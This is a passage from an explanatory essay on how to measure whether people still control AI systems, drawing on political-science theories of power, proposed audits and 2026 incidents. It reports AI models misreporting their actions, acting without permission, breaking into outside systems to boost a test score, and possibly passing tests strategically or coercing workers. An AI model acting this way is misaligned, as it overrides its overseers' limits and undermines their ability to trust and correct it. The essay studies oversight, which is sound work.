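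AI could become self-sufficient before θ reaches 1. An AI population might survive without people but produce only half as much as it would with them, in which case θ would be 0.5 and people would still have something to bargain with. Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability, since AI could be capable of running power stations while people still ran all of them.

Current AI systems are far from self-sufficient. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that AI now needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. She would like someone to map the whole production chain and track how that number shrinks.

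Chips are probably the hardest part to replace. Making them can take more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialized chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). Building a chip plant takes three to five years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

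Much of the knowledge in these plants is also unwritten. Lee thinks that if every semiconductor worker disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because automating chip production would be very profitable, and expects smarter systems to work out the rest by trial and error.

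AI also needs a great deal of electricity, and people still have to build and repair the power stations and lines that supply it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projected that AI computing would use about as much electricity in 2026 as Austria or Finland, and that the largest training runs in 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts.

Robots could eventually do this work, and their numbers are growing fast. Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). But few of them do industrial work. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that over 60 percent of shipments in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research and producing training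 data, while 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehousing. The manufacturer UBTech said its Walker S2 robots reached 30 to 50 percent of human productivity, and only in certain tasks such as stacking boxes, according to VnExpress' *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans*. Tesla has begun producing its Optimus robot and could deliver the first ones to customers in 2027, according to Owens' *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (2026).

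Counterpoint expects robot shipments to exceed 50,000 in 2026, about three times as many as in 2025. If shipments kept tripling each year, they would pass 100 million a year in 2033. If they only doubled, it would take until 2037. Lee doubts that such a trend has begun, because today's robots have poor hands and break down too often. A robot that needs a new elbow motor every week creates work for a human mechanic. He also expects companies to prefer specialized machines that do 95 to 99 percent of a job and to hire people for the rest, such as crawling under buildings to connect cables or being at a particular mine in Chile when a machine stops.

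Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five, while Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. They agree about an intermediate stage, in which AI makes the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces do the physical work it cannot do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots replace everyone, though he hopes people would refuse.

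At that stage AI would still depend on people, but most of humanity might have very little leverage. Lee thinks AI would still need tens of millions of workers, while Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough. She points out that an AI system could coerce a group that small or find enough willing helpers, and workers who only follow instructions are easy to replace.

### Whether people could still impose costs

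As θ rises, people depend more on γ, and the most obvious way to punish AI is to switch off the chips it runs on. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. It focuses more on stopping new systems than on punishing existing ones, but both require governments to find and control the hardware. They could probably do so now, because most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers.

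Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, but running it takes only a few. The files of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, so anyone can copy them, and no government could easily prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Peter Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability is also falling, by a factor estimated at anywhere from 3 to 60 a year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 41 chips five years from now. At the fastest, it would take about three chips two years from now. Governments that monitored only large data centers would then miss the training run.

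Dependence on AI could weaken governments even if they knew where every chip was. Peter Barnett lists this dependence among the changes that would be difficult to reverse. In Mohseni's terms, people who depend on AI would lose more if bargaining failed, so they would accept a worse deal.

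## Which measurements would show that humans no longer decide

AI might still carry out every instruction from people who had lost their leverage over it, because they had stopped asking for anything that it or its owners would resist. Political scientists faced a similar problem in the 1950s and 1960s, when they tried to establish who held power in American cities and in Congress. Their answers explain why a calm period is weak evidence of human control and what better evidence would look like.

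### Power as a difference between two probabilities

In his 1957 article "The Concept of Power", the political scientist Robert Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. All the drivers would comply, but nobody would say he had power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who makes traffic turn at an intersection does have power, because most of the drivers would otherwise have gone straight.

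Dahl therefore measured A's power over B as a difference. Let p1 be the probability that B does something if A tries to bring it about, and p2 the probability that B does it if A makes no attempt. A's power is then

M = p1 − p2.

Suppose a student has a 1 percent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor politely asks him to read it and the chance stays at 1 percent, M is 0. If the professor threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99 percent, M is 0.98. A log of orders and results gives only p1, so without an estimate of p2, nobody can tell whether the orders made any difference.

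Even with a complete record of orders, an observer can misidentify who decides. Dahl described a corporation whose president gets instant compliance with every new policy. An investigator then finds that the head of sales suggested each policy to him first. Dahl also found a flaw in a study in which he and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by how closely the Senate's decisions from 1946 to 1954 followed their votes. A senator with no views of his own, whom Dahl called a chameleon, would have ranked first if he always guessed correctly which side would win. An official who approves whatever an AI system was going to do anyway would look powerful for the same reason.

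*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) draws on Carl Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions. A president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass will see them all become law, but this does not give him power over Congress. The dispatcher who sends her last driver only on routes he likes is in the same position. Bachrach and Baratz also argued that people can use power to keep an issue from coming up, by confining debate to "safe" questions. They called this nondecision-making, and it leaves no vote, order or refusal for an observer to count.

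The choice of method can also determine the answer in advance. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz observed that sociologists kept finding power concentrated in American communities, while political scientists kept finding it widely spread.

Bachrach and Baratz spoke of power only where the two sides want different things. On their account, a sentry who threatens to shoot has no power over a trained soldier who halts because he believes in obeying sentries. By Dahl's measure, M, the sentry does have power, because the soldier would otherwise have walked on. Both descriptions are useful for AI. A system that follows orders because it shares its users' aims gives them a high M today, but its obedience does not show what it would do if its aims and theirs diverged.

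### What a quiet year is worth

An observation is informative if it is much more likely under one explanation than another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people see a 10 percent chance that they have lost control of some institution. A year without open conflict is 95 percent likely if they have kept control and 90 percent likely if they have lost it. Out of 1,000 such institutions, people would have lost control of 100 and kept control of 900. A quiet year would occur in 90 of the 100 and 855 of the 900. After a quiet year, the estimated chance that people have lost control is therefore 90 / (90 + 855), or about 9.5 percent, down from 10 percent.

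Suppose the people nominally in charge give an order that the other side does not want, and that such orders take effect 95 percent of the time if these people have kept control and 30 percent of the time if they have lost it. Some orders would still take effect after control is lost because the other side may not care enough to resist or may prefer to hide its strength.

| What happens | Chance if people have kept control | Chance if they have lost it | New estimate that they have lost it |
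|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet year | 95% | 90% | 9.5% |
| An order that nobody minds takes effect | 95% | 94% | 9.9% |
| An unwelcome order takes effect | 95% | 30% | 3.4% |
| An unwelcome order fails | 5% | 70% | 61% |

One unwelcome order that succeeds lowers the estimate about as much as 21 quiet years would. Even that comparison overstates the evidence from quiet years, because it treats each year as independent. Whatever kept people from resisting in the first year, such as a shared aim or a hopeless position, probably still does in the second.

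If people who have lost control tend to stop giving orders that conflict with the AI systems' goals, a year without conflict may be more likely after the loss than before it. In that case, such a year should slightly raise the estimated probability that humans have lost control.

### Why heavy use of AI is not enough

Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements for the economy, culture and politics. In the economy, they would track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labor and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money AI spends without supervision. In culture, they would track how much popular content people still create and how deep people's relationships with AI become. Their political indicators include the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security, and the complexity of legislation, which is a rough sign of whether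 people can understand the laws. They would also look for changes in one area that affect another, for example through AI's role in lobbying.

Most of these figures measure how much AI does rather than who decides. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online forum post, warns that people who use AI to write all of their code have not necessarily lost any power that matters. They may still make every decision they care about. The post suggests supplementing figures on AI use with other evidence, such as interviews with users.

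*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved. The figure could describe researchers who direct far more work than before, or researchers who approve work they no longer understand. Kulveit and colleagues list this distinction among their open questions, along with the level at which a loss of influence becomes critical.

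Other proposals would measure how AI behaves. Chin and colleagues mention one with seven indicators, including scheming, deception and the unauthorized acquisition of resources. These indicators could help people catch a rogue system, but they could all stay at zero while people handed their decisions to well-behaved systems.

### Measuring what people could still do

Some researchers define human power mathematically, by what a person could bring about. In principle, this measure could reveal a loss of control even when no conflict has occurred, because it does not depend on whether anyone has tried to use that power.

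One such quantity, empowerment, measures how strongly a person's actions influence later states of the world. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) contrasts it with measures of which states are still reachable. Suppose an assistant takes over a person's keys to a building and opens doors for her when it chooses. Reachability does not change, since she can still get to every room, but her empowerment falls because her own actions no longer determine where she ends up.

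High empowerment may still be of little use. In the forum post's example, an AI gives someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons, so each button has an enormous effect but he cannot use it to get what he wants. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, instead measure how many possible goals a person could attain, given a model of how people actually behave, including their mistakes. Someone who can reliably attain any of eight goals scores 3 bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and losing half of those goals lowers her score by 1 bit. Under their preferred setting, a goal she would attain only half the time counts a quarter as much as one she would always attain.

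*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* measures power by what a person could secure whatever the AI advised. Let ε be the fraction of the time that she follows its advice. Suppose she chooses between a good and a bad option every day, and the AI always recommends the bad one. She would still choose well on a fraction 1 − ε of days, and that is the most she can guarantee. The guarantee shrinks as she relies on the AI more, even if its advice has been excellent so far. Reliance changes with each use:

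new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how strongly a use builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. With η = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, no single use adds more than 5 percentage points. Yet reliance climbs from zero toward 83 percent, at which point she can guarantee a good choice on only 17 percent of days.

The length of the test also matters. In one of the paper's examples, an AI that seeks approval gains from building reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not fifteen, so a fifteen-round trial would reveal no problem.

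These definitions work best in small models. To apply them to a ministry, someone would need a list of its possible goals and a good account of how its officials behave. The definitions are more useful as a guide to what cruder indicators should measure.

### Reversing a decision and working without AI

The most direct indicator is whether people can reverse a decision that someone else has reason to defend. Such an attempt sets the two sides against each other, so the result probably depends on who is in control. An auditor could list every attempt to cancel or change an AI-run arrangement and record whether the change took effect, how long it took and whether it lasted.

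The list also needs a comparison group. Suppose officials tried to cancel 20 AI contracts and 12 ended within a year, while 10 of 20 similar contracts ended without any attempt to cancel them. The success rate is 60 percent, but Dahl's M, the difference between the two rates, is only 0.1. A success rate that falls as the other side has more to lose would be alarming, as would reversals that officials announce and nobody carries out.

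Officials can make this indicator look good by attempting only the reversals they expect to win, so the auditor should also look for proposals they dropped and ask why. A reversal may also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a penalty clause, a software fault or opposition from other people.

The right to switch a system off gives people little control if they cannot bear the consequences. An institution can test whether they can by running a service without AI and measuring how long it takes to reach a tolerable standard and how much that costs. Pilots must regularly fly without autopilot, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that institutions should require similar practice from people who work with AI.

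If restoring a service without its software would take longer than the public can wait, that should cause alarm, especially if the gap grows from one drill to the next. For example, a benefits office might be able to delay payments for two weeks before claimants run out of food, but need four months to hire and train enough staff to replace its software. Its managers could order a shutdown, but they would have to cancel it before the new staff were ready.

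An announced drill may overstate how well an office can work without its software, because managers can prepare for it and assign their most experienced staff. One office may also recover quickly by borrowing people from others, which would not work if every office lost its software in the same week. A drill can also overstate the loss of human control. A city cannot last long without electricity, but the power grid does not decide what the city does. Dependence shows how much an AI system or its owner could demand, but other evidence is needed to tell whether they are demanding it.

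### Planted errors

Rubber-stamping means approving a system's decisions without being able or willing to reject the bad ones. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, explain how conscientious people come to do it. AI agents ask for approval so often that users stop paying attention. People also tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. Those who rarely do the work themselves lose the skill to check it, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation.

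A reviewer can have a high approval rate without rubber-stamping. If a system is wrong 1 percent of the time, a perfect reviewer will approve 99 percent of its decisions, and a reviewer who never reads them will approve 100 percent. To tell the two apart, an auditor can plant decisions that the reviewer should reject and count how many are approved. The forum post recommends this, and Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal to check whether a company's safeguards would catch an AI told to sabotage its research. It would be alarming if reviewers caught a smaller share of the planted decisions over time, or if they missed grave errors as often as trivial ones.

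An experiment on AI reviewers shows what the method can miss. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak did not measure false positives, which matter because a reviewer who objects to everything would catch every planted error. It is also unclear whether the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

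Tests of human reviewers have a similar weakness. Most experiments on human oversight use artificial checking tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). A person who does well for an hour in a study may do worse on an ordinary afternoon with 300 approvals to get through.

Catching an error also does not mean anyone will act on it. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that an institution may stay silent for fear of liability, or respond slowly to a failure that its reviewers have correctly identified. Such an institution would still get full marks on a test that measures only detection.

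*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like control but lack its substance. It recommends examining how often reviewers escalate a problem, how good their overrides are, and whether they could change outcomes. The JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, warns that the human overseer can become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for a system's defects, which may give an institution a reason to keep a powerless reviewer.

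### Predicting what a system will do

People can choose sensibly between options only if they have some idea of what each would lead to. An auditor could test whether the people responsible for a system can predict its behavior by describing new cases to them, having them write down what the system will do, and then running it. The auditor would need to compare their accuracy with that of a simple rule, such as always guessing that the system will do what it did last time. If they can't predict better than that rule in unusual, high-stakes cases, they are probably not controlling the system in those cases.

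The forum post gives the example of an artist who has a picture in mind and can produce it. Someone who prompts an image generator and picks the best result is closer to a curator. The pictures may be just as good, but the curator has less control over how they look.

Bodkin and colleagues propose that AI companies undergo comprehension audits, which test understanding more broadly. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, and the people responsible for it must explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. They must know the research design and how the code behaves, but they don't have to explain the internal causes of a model's behavior beyond what the field understands.

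Either prediction or control can exist without the other. A prisoner may know the guards' routine exactly and still be unable to leave. A homeowner may have no idea how an electrician will rewire her house, yet still get the lights she asked for and be free to hire someone else next time. Failure to predict results is therefore more worrying than failure to predict methods.

### Who sets the goals and supplies the information

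An AI system that chose the goals, or chose the people who check on it, could let humans win every smaller dispute and still be in control. Dahl's corporation example suggests how to look for this. An investigator can sample important decisions and trace who first proposed each one, which alternatives the decision-makers never saw, and how much of the proposal they changed. It would be a bad sign if people mainly altered the wording, or if the AI system or its owner picked the overseers.

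A head of sales who always makes the first proposal may have learned what the president likes and suggested nothing else, in which case the president's wishes still decide the outcome. Someone has to reject a proposal to find out who decides. The overseers' independence is also a matter of degree. The World Economic Forum notes that the European Union's AI Office must draw much of its expertise from the organizations it regulates, and attributes this to a shortage of knowledge elsewhere. Appointments may also be a late indicator, since rulers who lost power but kept their titles usually lost their revenue or their army before they lost the final say over high office.

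Every other indicator depends on good information. Bachrach and Baratz distinguish power from manipulation, in which someone complies without noticing that anyone has made a demand. People who learn about an AI system mainly from that system would be easy to manipulate. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that his colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world." Another OpenAI researcher described having to use one copy of a model to read another copy's output.

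An auditor could trace each figure in a board report to its source and count how many come from something a person or a separate instrument observed. Finding none would be alarming, as would repeated manual checks showing that the AI's reports were too favorable to it. Sources that look independent can still rely on the same model or data. Human reports can also be less accurate than the AI's, so a disagreement between them does not show which is wrong.

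Asking people whether they feel in control is the easiest measurement but one of the least reliable. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on real conversations with Claude in which users rated conversations favorably even when their beliefs, values or actions became less in touch with reality. *Who's in Charge?* therefore defines disempowerment partly by how inaccurate people's beliefs about reality are, regardless of how satisfied they are.

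### What AI still needs from people

People have leverage over AI systems because they can withhold the labor, chips and electricity those systems need. Researchers could measure this leverage after a strike, a power cut or a halt in chip exports by recording how much AI output fell, how soon, and for how long. They could also count the workers whose absence would stop a system and the suppliers who could replace them. If a long strike made little difference, or if the essential workers had become few enough for someone to replace or coerce them all, people would have little leverage left.

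If the interruption lasts only a few weeks, spare parts and stored fuel can make AI look independent when it is not. Averages can have the opposite effect and hide people's loss of influence. Labor has received about 60 percent of US GDP for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. That share could hold steady if a small group of specialists earned enormous salaries while everyone else lost their bargaining power.

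People can be needed without being in charge. The East India Company relied on Indian officials to collect taxes in Bengal for years after it took over the revenue.

### Easy tests and false alarms

An institution that wants to appear in control will tend to choose tests it can pass. In the example, a successful order that nobody minds lowers the estimated probability that people have lost control only from 10 to 9.9 percent, so a long list of such successes adds little evidence. Before a test, the organizers should write down what the other side would lose if the order took effect, and how likely the order would be to succeed if people had already lost control. A capable AI system might also recognize a test and comply to protect something it values more. Surprise tests make this harder but do not rule it out.

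Tests with real stakes can cause harm. Switching off a hospital's software for a day may hurt patients, and a failed attempt shows how weak the nominal authority is. Bachrach and Baratz add that even a successful use of power can reduce it. A president who trades a job for a vote in Congress has one fewer job to offer. A child punished by losing a favorite toy may find the loss bearable and misbehave again. Similarly, a company that gets through a week's suspension of its AI system may fear the regulator less afterward.

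False alarms are likely when many institutions run tests. If an unwelcome order fails 5 percent of the time even when people are in control, twenty institutions under human control that each run one test have a 64 percent chance of at least one failure. The obvious response to a failure is to repeat the test. A second failure would raise the estimated probability that humans have lost control from 61 to 96 percent, while a success would lower it to 33 percent. This assumes that the results are independent, which they are not if the same software fault affected both.

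Whether 33 percent is low enough to relax depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If ignoring a real loss of control would do four times as much harm as a needless intervention, people should intervene whenever the estimate is above 20 percent, so they should still act at 33 percent. But if they often intervene needlessly, they may learn to ignore the alarm, much as reviewers who get frequent requests for approval learn to stop reading them.

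A fixed threshold makes a bad result harder to explain away, but it can also become a target. In a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one AI researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying risk. Combining the indicators into a single score would not solve this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that there is no agreed scale for society's capacity to control AI, and an average could hide a fatal weakness. For example, reviewers who catch every planted error are little help if the consequences of rejecting the system would be too severe for anyone to do it.

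Someone also has to act on the results. Bodkin and colleagues propose that a failed comprehension audit should stop the affected work until the responsible people can show that they understand it, and that repeated failures should suspend the whole unit's permission to release anything. Another test of control would be whether a company followed these rules when a deadline was close.

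## What has happened when people tried to stop, correct or check AI systems

In 2026, AI developers, the US government and American voters each tried to stop some part of AI development. Companies stood to lose time or money in every case, so these attempts give some evidence about who could overrule whom. Researchers have also studied a more ordinary kind of control by measuring how well people check AI's work.

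### A model that OpenAI kept back

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. It was also more prone to continue tasks without asking the user's permission and to use outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

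OpenAI held back a model whose main selling point, its greater persistence in completing tasks, was closely tied to one of its faults, unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the company had to balance the two (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). By holding the model back, OpenAI gave up an improvement that customers would probably have paid for.

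The loss was fairly small, though. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before, so it already had new products to sell. Customers waited a matter of weeks for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in mid-November.

The decision shows that safety staff at OpenAI could overrule a launch date. It is weaker evidence that the company could control a model that resisted, because keeping a model off the market doesn't require the model's cooperation. A model that misled its testers more skillfully might also have passed the tests.

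That summer, AI that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Modal Labs, which rents out computing power, to try to raise its score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). People could still stop the work, but they did so only after the AI had gone outside its limits.

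In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the breach and early evidence that the upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. The company promised stronger monitoring and security, and launched GPT-6 Astra the next month. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's system for halting the output of its research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That figure excludes the time between the first sign of trouble and the decision.

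### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the files anyone would need to copy it. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

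*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to alignment and related projects. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

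Both numbers could be right, because the first measures what Anthropic gave up and the second measures what everyone else gained from it. Anthropic could lose six weeks to its rivals while the date when somebody builds a dangerous system hardly changes.

The forecasters expect the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. They estimate that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In the group's model, this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are all very uncertain. The group wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so it may be inclined to find smaller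 steps inadequate, but in its model some of them have a real effect.

### Whether a voluntary halt proves much

Outsiders have trouble telling whether a halt disrupts a developer's plans or fits them. Under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and been about to move on to later stages of training anyway. If so, the order to pause would have changed nothing, and by Dahl's measure it would show no power.

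Another commenter pointed out that staff had been reassigned, which is harder to explain as part of a normal schedule. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators could check this by comparing the company's earlier training plans with what it did in November and December.

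Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay. Share prices move for many reasons, and the company had been listed for less than two weeks, so the rise does not prove that investors liked the delay. But the halt would have been a stronger test if shareholders had tried to block it.

Critics have also asked who should set the pace. After Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, Dave Karpf observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the AI race, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. A company in the lead has the least to lose if everyone slows down together. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier," and called Anthropic's earlier, temporary changes of pace only a good first step.

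Anthropic has said that a pause would hold only if all the leading developers took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The halts of 2026 met neither condition, since OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own activity for weeks while their competitors carried on. Amodei considers stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable," although he says the company would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

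A longer halt may also become harder to order. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The reviewers believed much of the acceleration came from AI assistance. If the acceleration continues, a developer will give up more progress in each month of delay than in the one before, and will have more reason to refuse a halt.

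### Orders from a government and from voters

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in Lawfare, describes how this worked. Anthropic took the models off the market for 19 days despite having a clear commercial reason to keep selling them. Of the halts described here, this one is the best evidence that an outside authority could overrule a leading AI developer.

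The government also seems to have had more power than its own documents indicated. An executive order that June had called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give officials early access to their best models, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's article concludes that, in practice, this became a licensing system. Reading only the order would have led someone to underestimate the government's power, as reading only the treaty of 1800 would have done for British power in Hyderabad.

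The episode still tested a narrow kind of control. Anthropic is an American company that runs its models on computers it can manage, so it could withdraw the models everywhere by changing its own service. No agency could do the same with a model whose files thousands of people had already downloaded. Customers could also turn to rival models during those 19 days, so their experience is weak evidence of whether they could have coped without AI.

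Voters tried to restrict AI's supply of land and electricity instead. On November 3, 2026, they sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire, citing a count by CNBC, put the number at 41 measures in ten states. The news organization Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

The industry wanted to pass this test and failed. But it is too early to know how much construction the measures will prevent, and a company turned away by one town may build in another. In that case, voters would have controlled what happened to their own water and power bills, which were among their main complaints, without changing how much computing power AI developers had. To find out whether voters can slow AI, someone would need to follow the rejected projects and count how many the companies abandoned rather than moved.

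### Whether reviewers catch wrong answers

People rarely halt AI systems, but they check AI's work every day. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a language model. All the physicians had taken 20 hours of training in how to use AI. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These physicians scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent for those who got advice without errors.

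The comparison group had correct advice on every case, so some of the difference may reflect help the other physicians did not get, rather than errors they missed. A group with no AI would be a better comparison.

Shaw and Nave made that comparison in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, released in early 2026. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Some could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowered accuracy by 15 points when it was wrong. People who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers about 80 percent of the time. Having the assistant also made people more confident, even though it was often wrong.

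Paying people for correct answers and showing them their results did not remove this effect. The physicians did worse with bad advice even on questions from their own profession, although people might take more care at work, where a medical diagnosis matters much more than a puzzle in an online experiment.

These results also help explain why people stop checking. If the assistant is right with probability q, access to it improves accuracy on average whenever

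25q > 15(1 − q),

which means whenever q is above 0.375. An assistant would have to be wrong more than 62 percent of the time before these people did better without it. Current models are right far more often than that on most questions, so trusting them usually pays. A person can reasonably defer to such a system and still fail as a safeguard, because a safeguard matters only in the cases where the system is wrong.

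Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. In a study at four Polish centers, endoscopists working without AI found adenomas in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before the centers adopted AI and in 22.4 percent afterward. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so a change in workload or patients could account for part of the decline.

### How closely people read AI-written code

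Software gives a more detailed picture because programmers keep unusually good records of their work. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe et al., 2025) examined 567 sets of proposed changes that people had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8 percent of them, and 54.9 percent of the accepted ones went in without further modification, so about 46 percent of all the proposals were adopted exactly as submitted.

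That figure is an upper limit on how much of this code the maintainers accepted without reading. They may have read some of it and changed nothing because it was already good or because the person who submitted it had fixed it beforehand.

In a survey that the software company Sonar published in January 2026, 96 percent of developers said they did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 percent said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it benefits from results like these. Developers may also overstate how careful they are, in which case the share who always check would be lower than 48 percent.

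A 2025 METR experiment gives a reason to distrust such reports. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, and the researchers chose at random which ones they could use AI on. Using AI made the developers 19 percent slower, but afterward they believed it had made them 20 percent faster. They seem to have checked the AI's work, since they accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions and three-quarters of them said they read every line of AI-written code. The models of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown and the rejection rate do not describe current practice. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is more likely to have lasted, because it does not depend on how good the models are.

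Experience changes how people supervise an agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of Claude Code automatically approved all its actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

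People may be giving up control as they get used to the tool, or they may have stopped approving each small step and instead watch for the moments that matter, as a manager does with a trusted employee. The higher rate of interruption favors the second explanation but does not settle the question. The figures do not show how many bad actions users failed to interrupt, and people who trust a tool with harder work will also have more occasions to step in.

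The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so in future reviewers may have less evidence of what a model is doing, even if they read everything they are shown.

### Users who hand over their own decisions

Some people ask AI to decide personal matters for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and their co-authors used an automated system to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, mostly from a single week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, adopt a value judgment that was not really their own, or act against their own values.

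| What the conversation could distort | Rate of severe cases | Approximate number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| The user's picture of reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1,150 |
| The user's value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | 710 |
| The user's actions | 1 in 6,000 | 250 |

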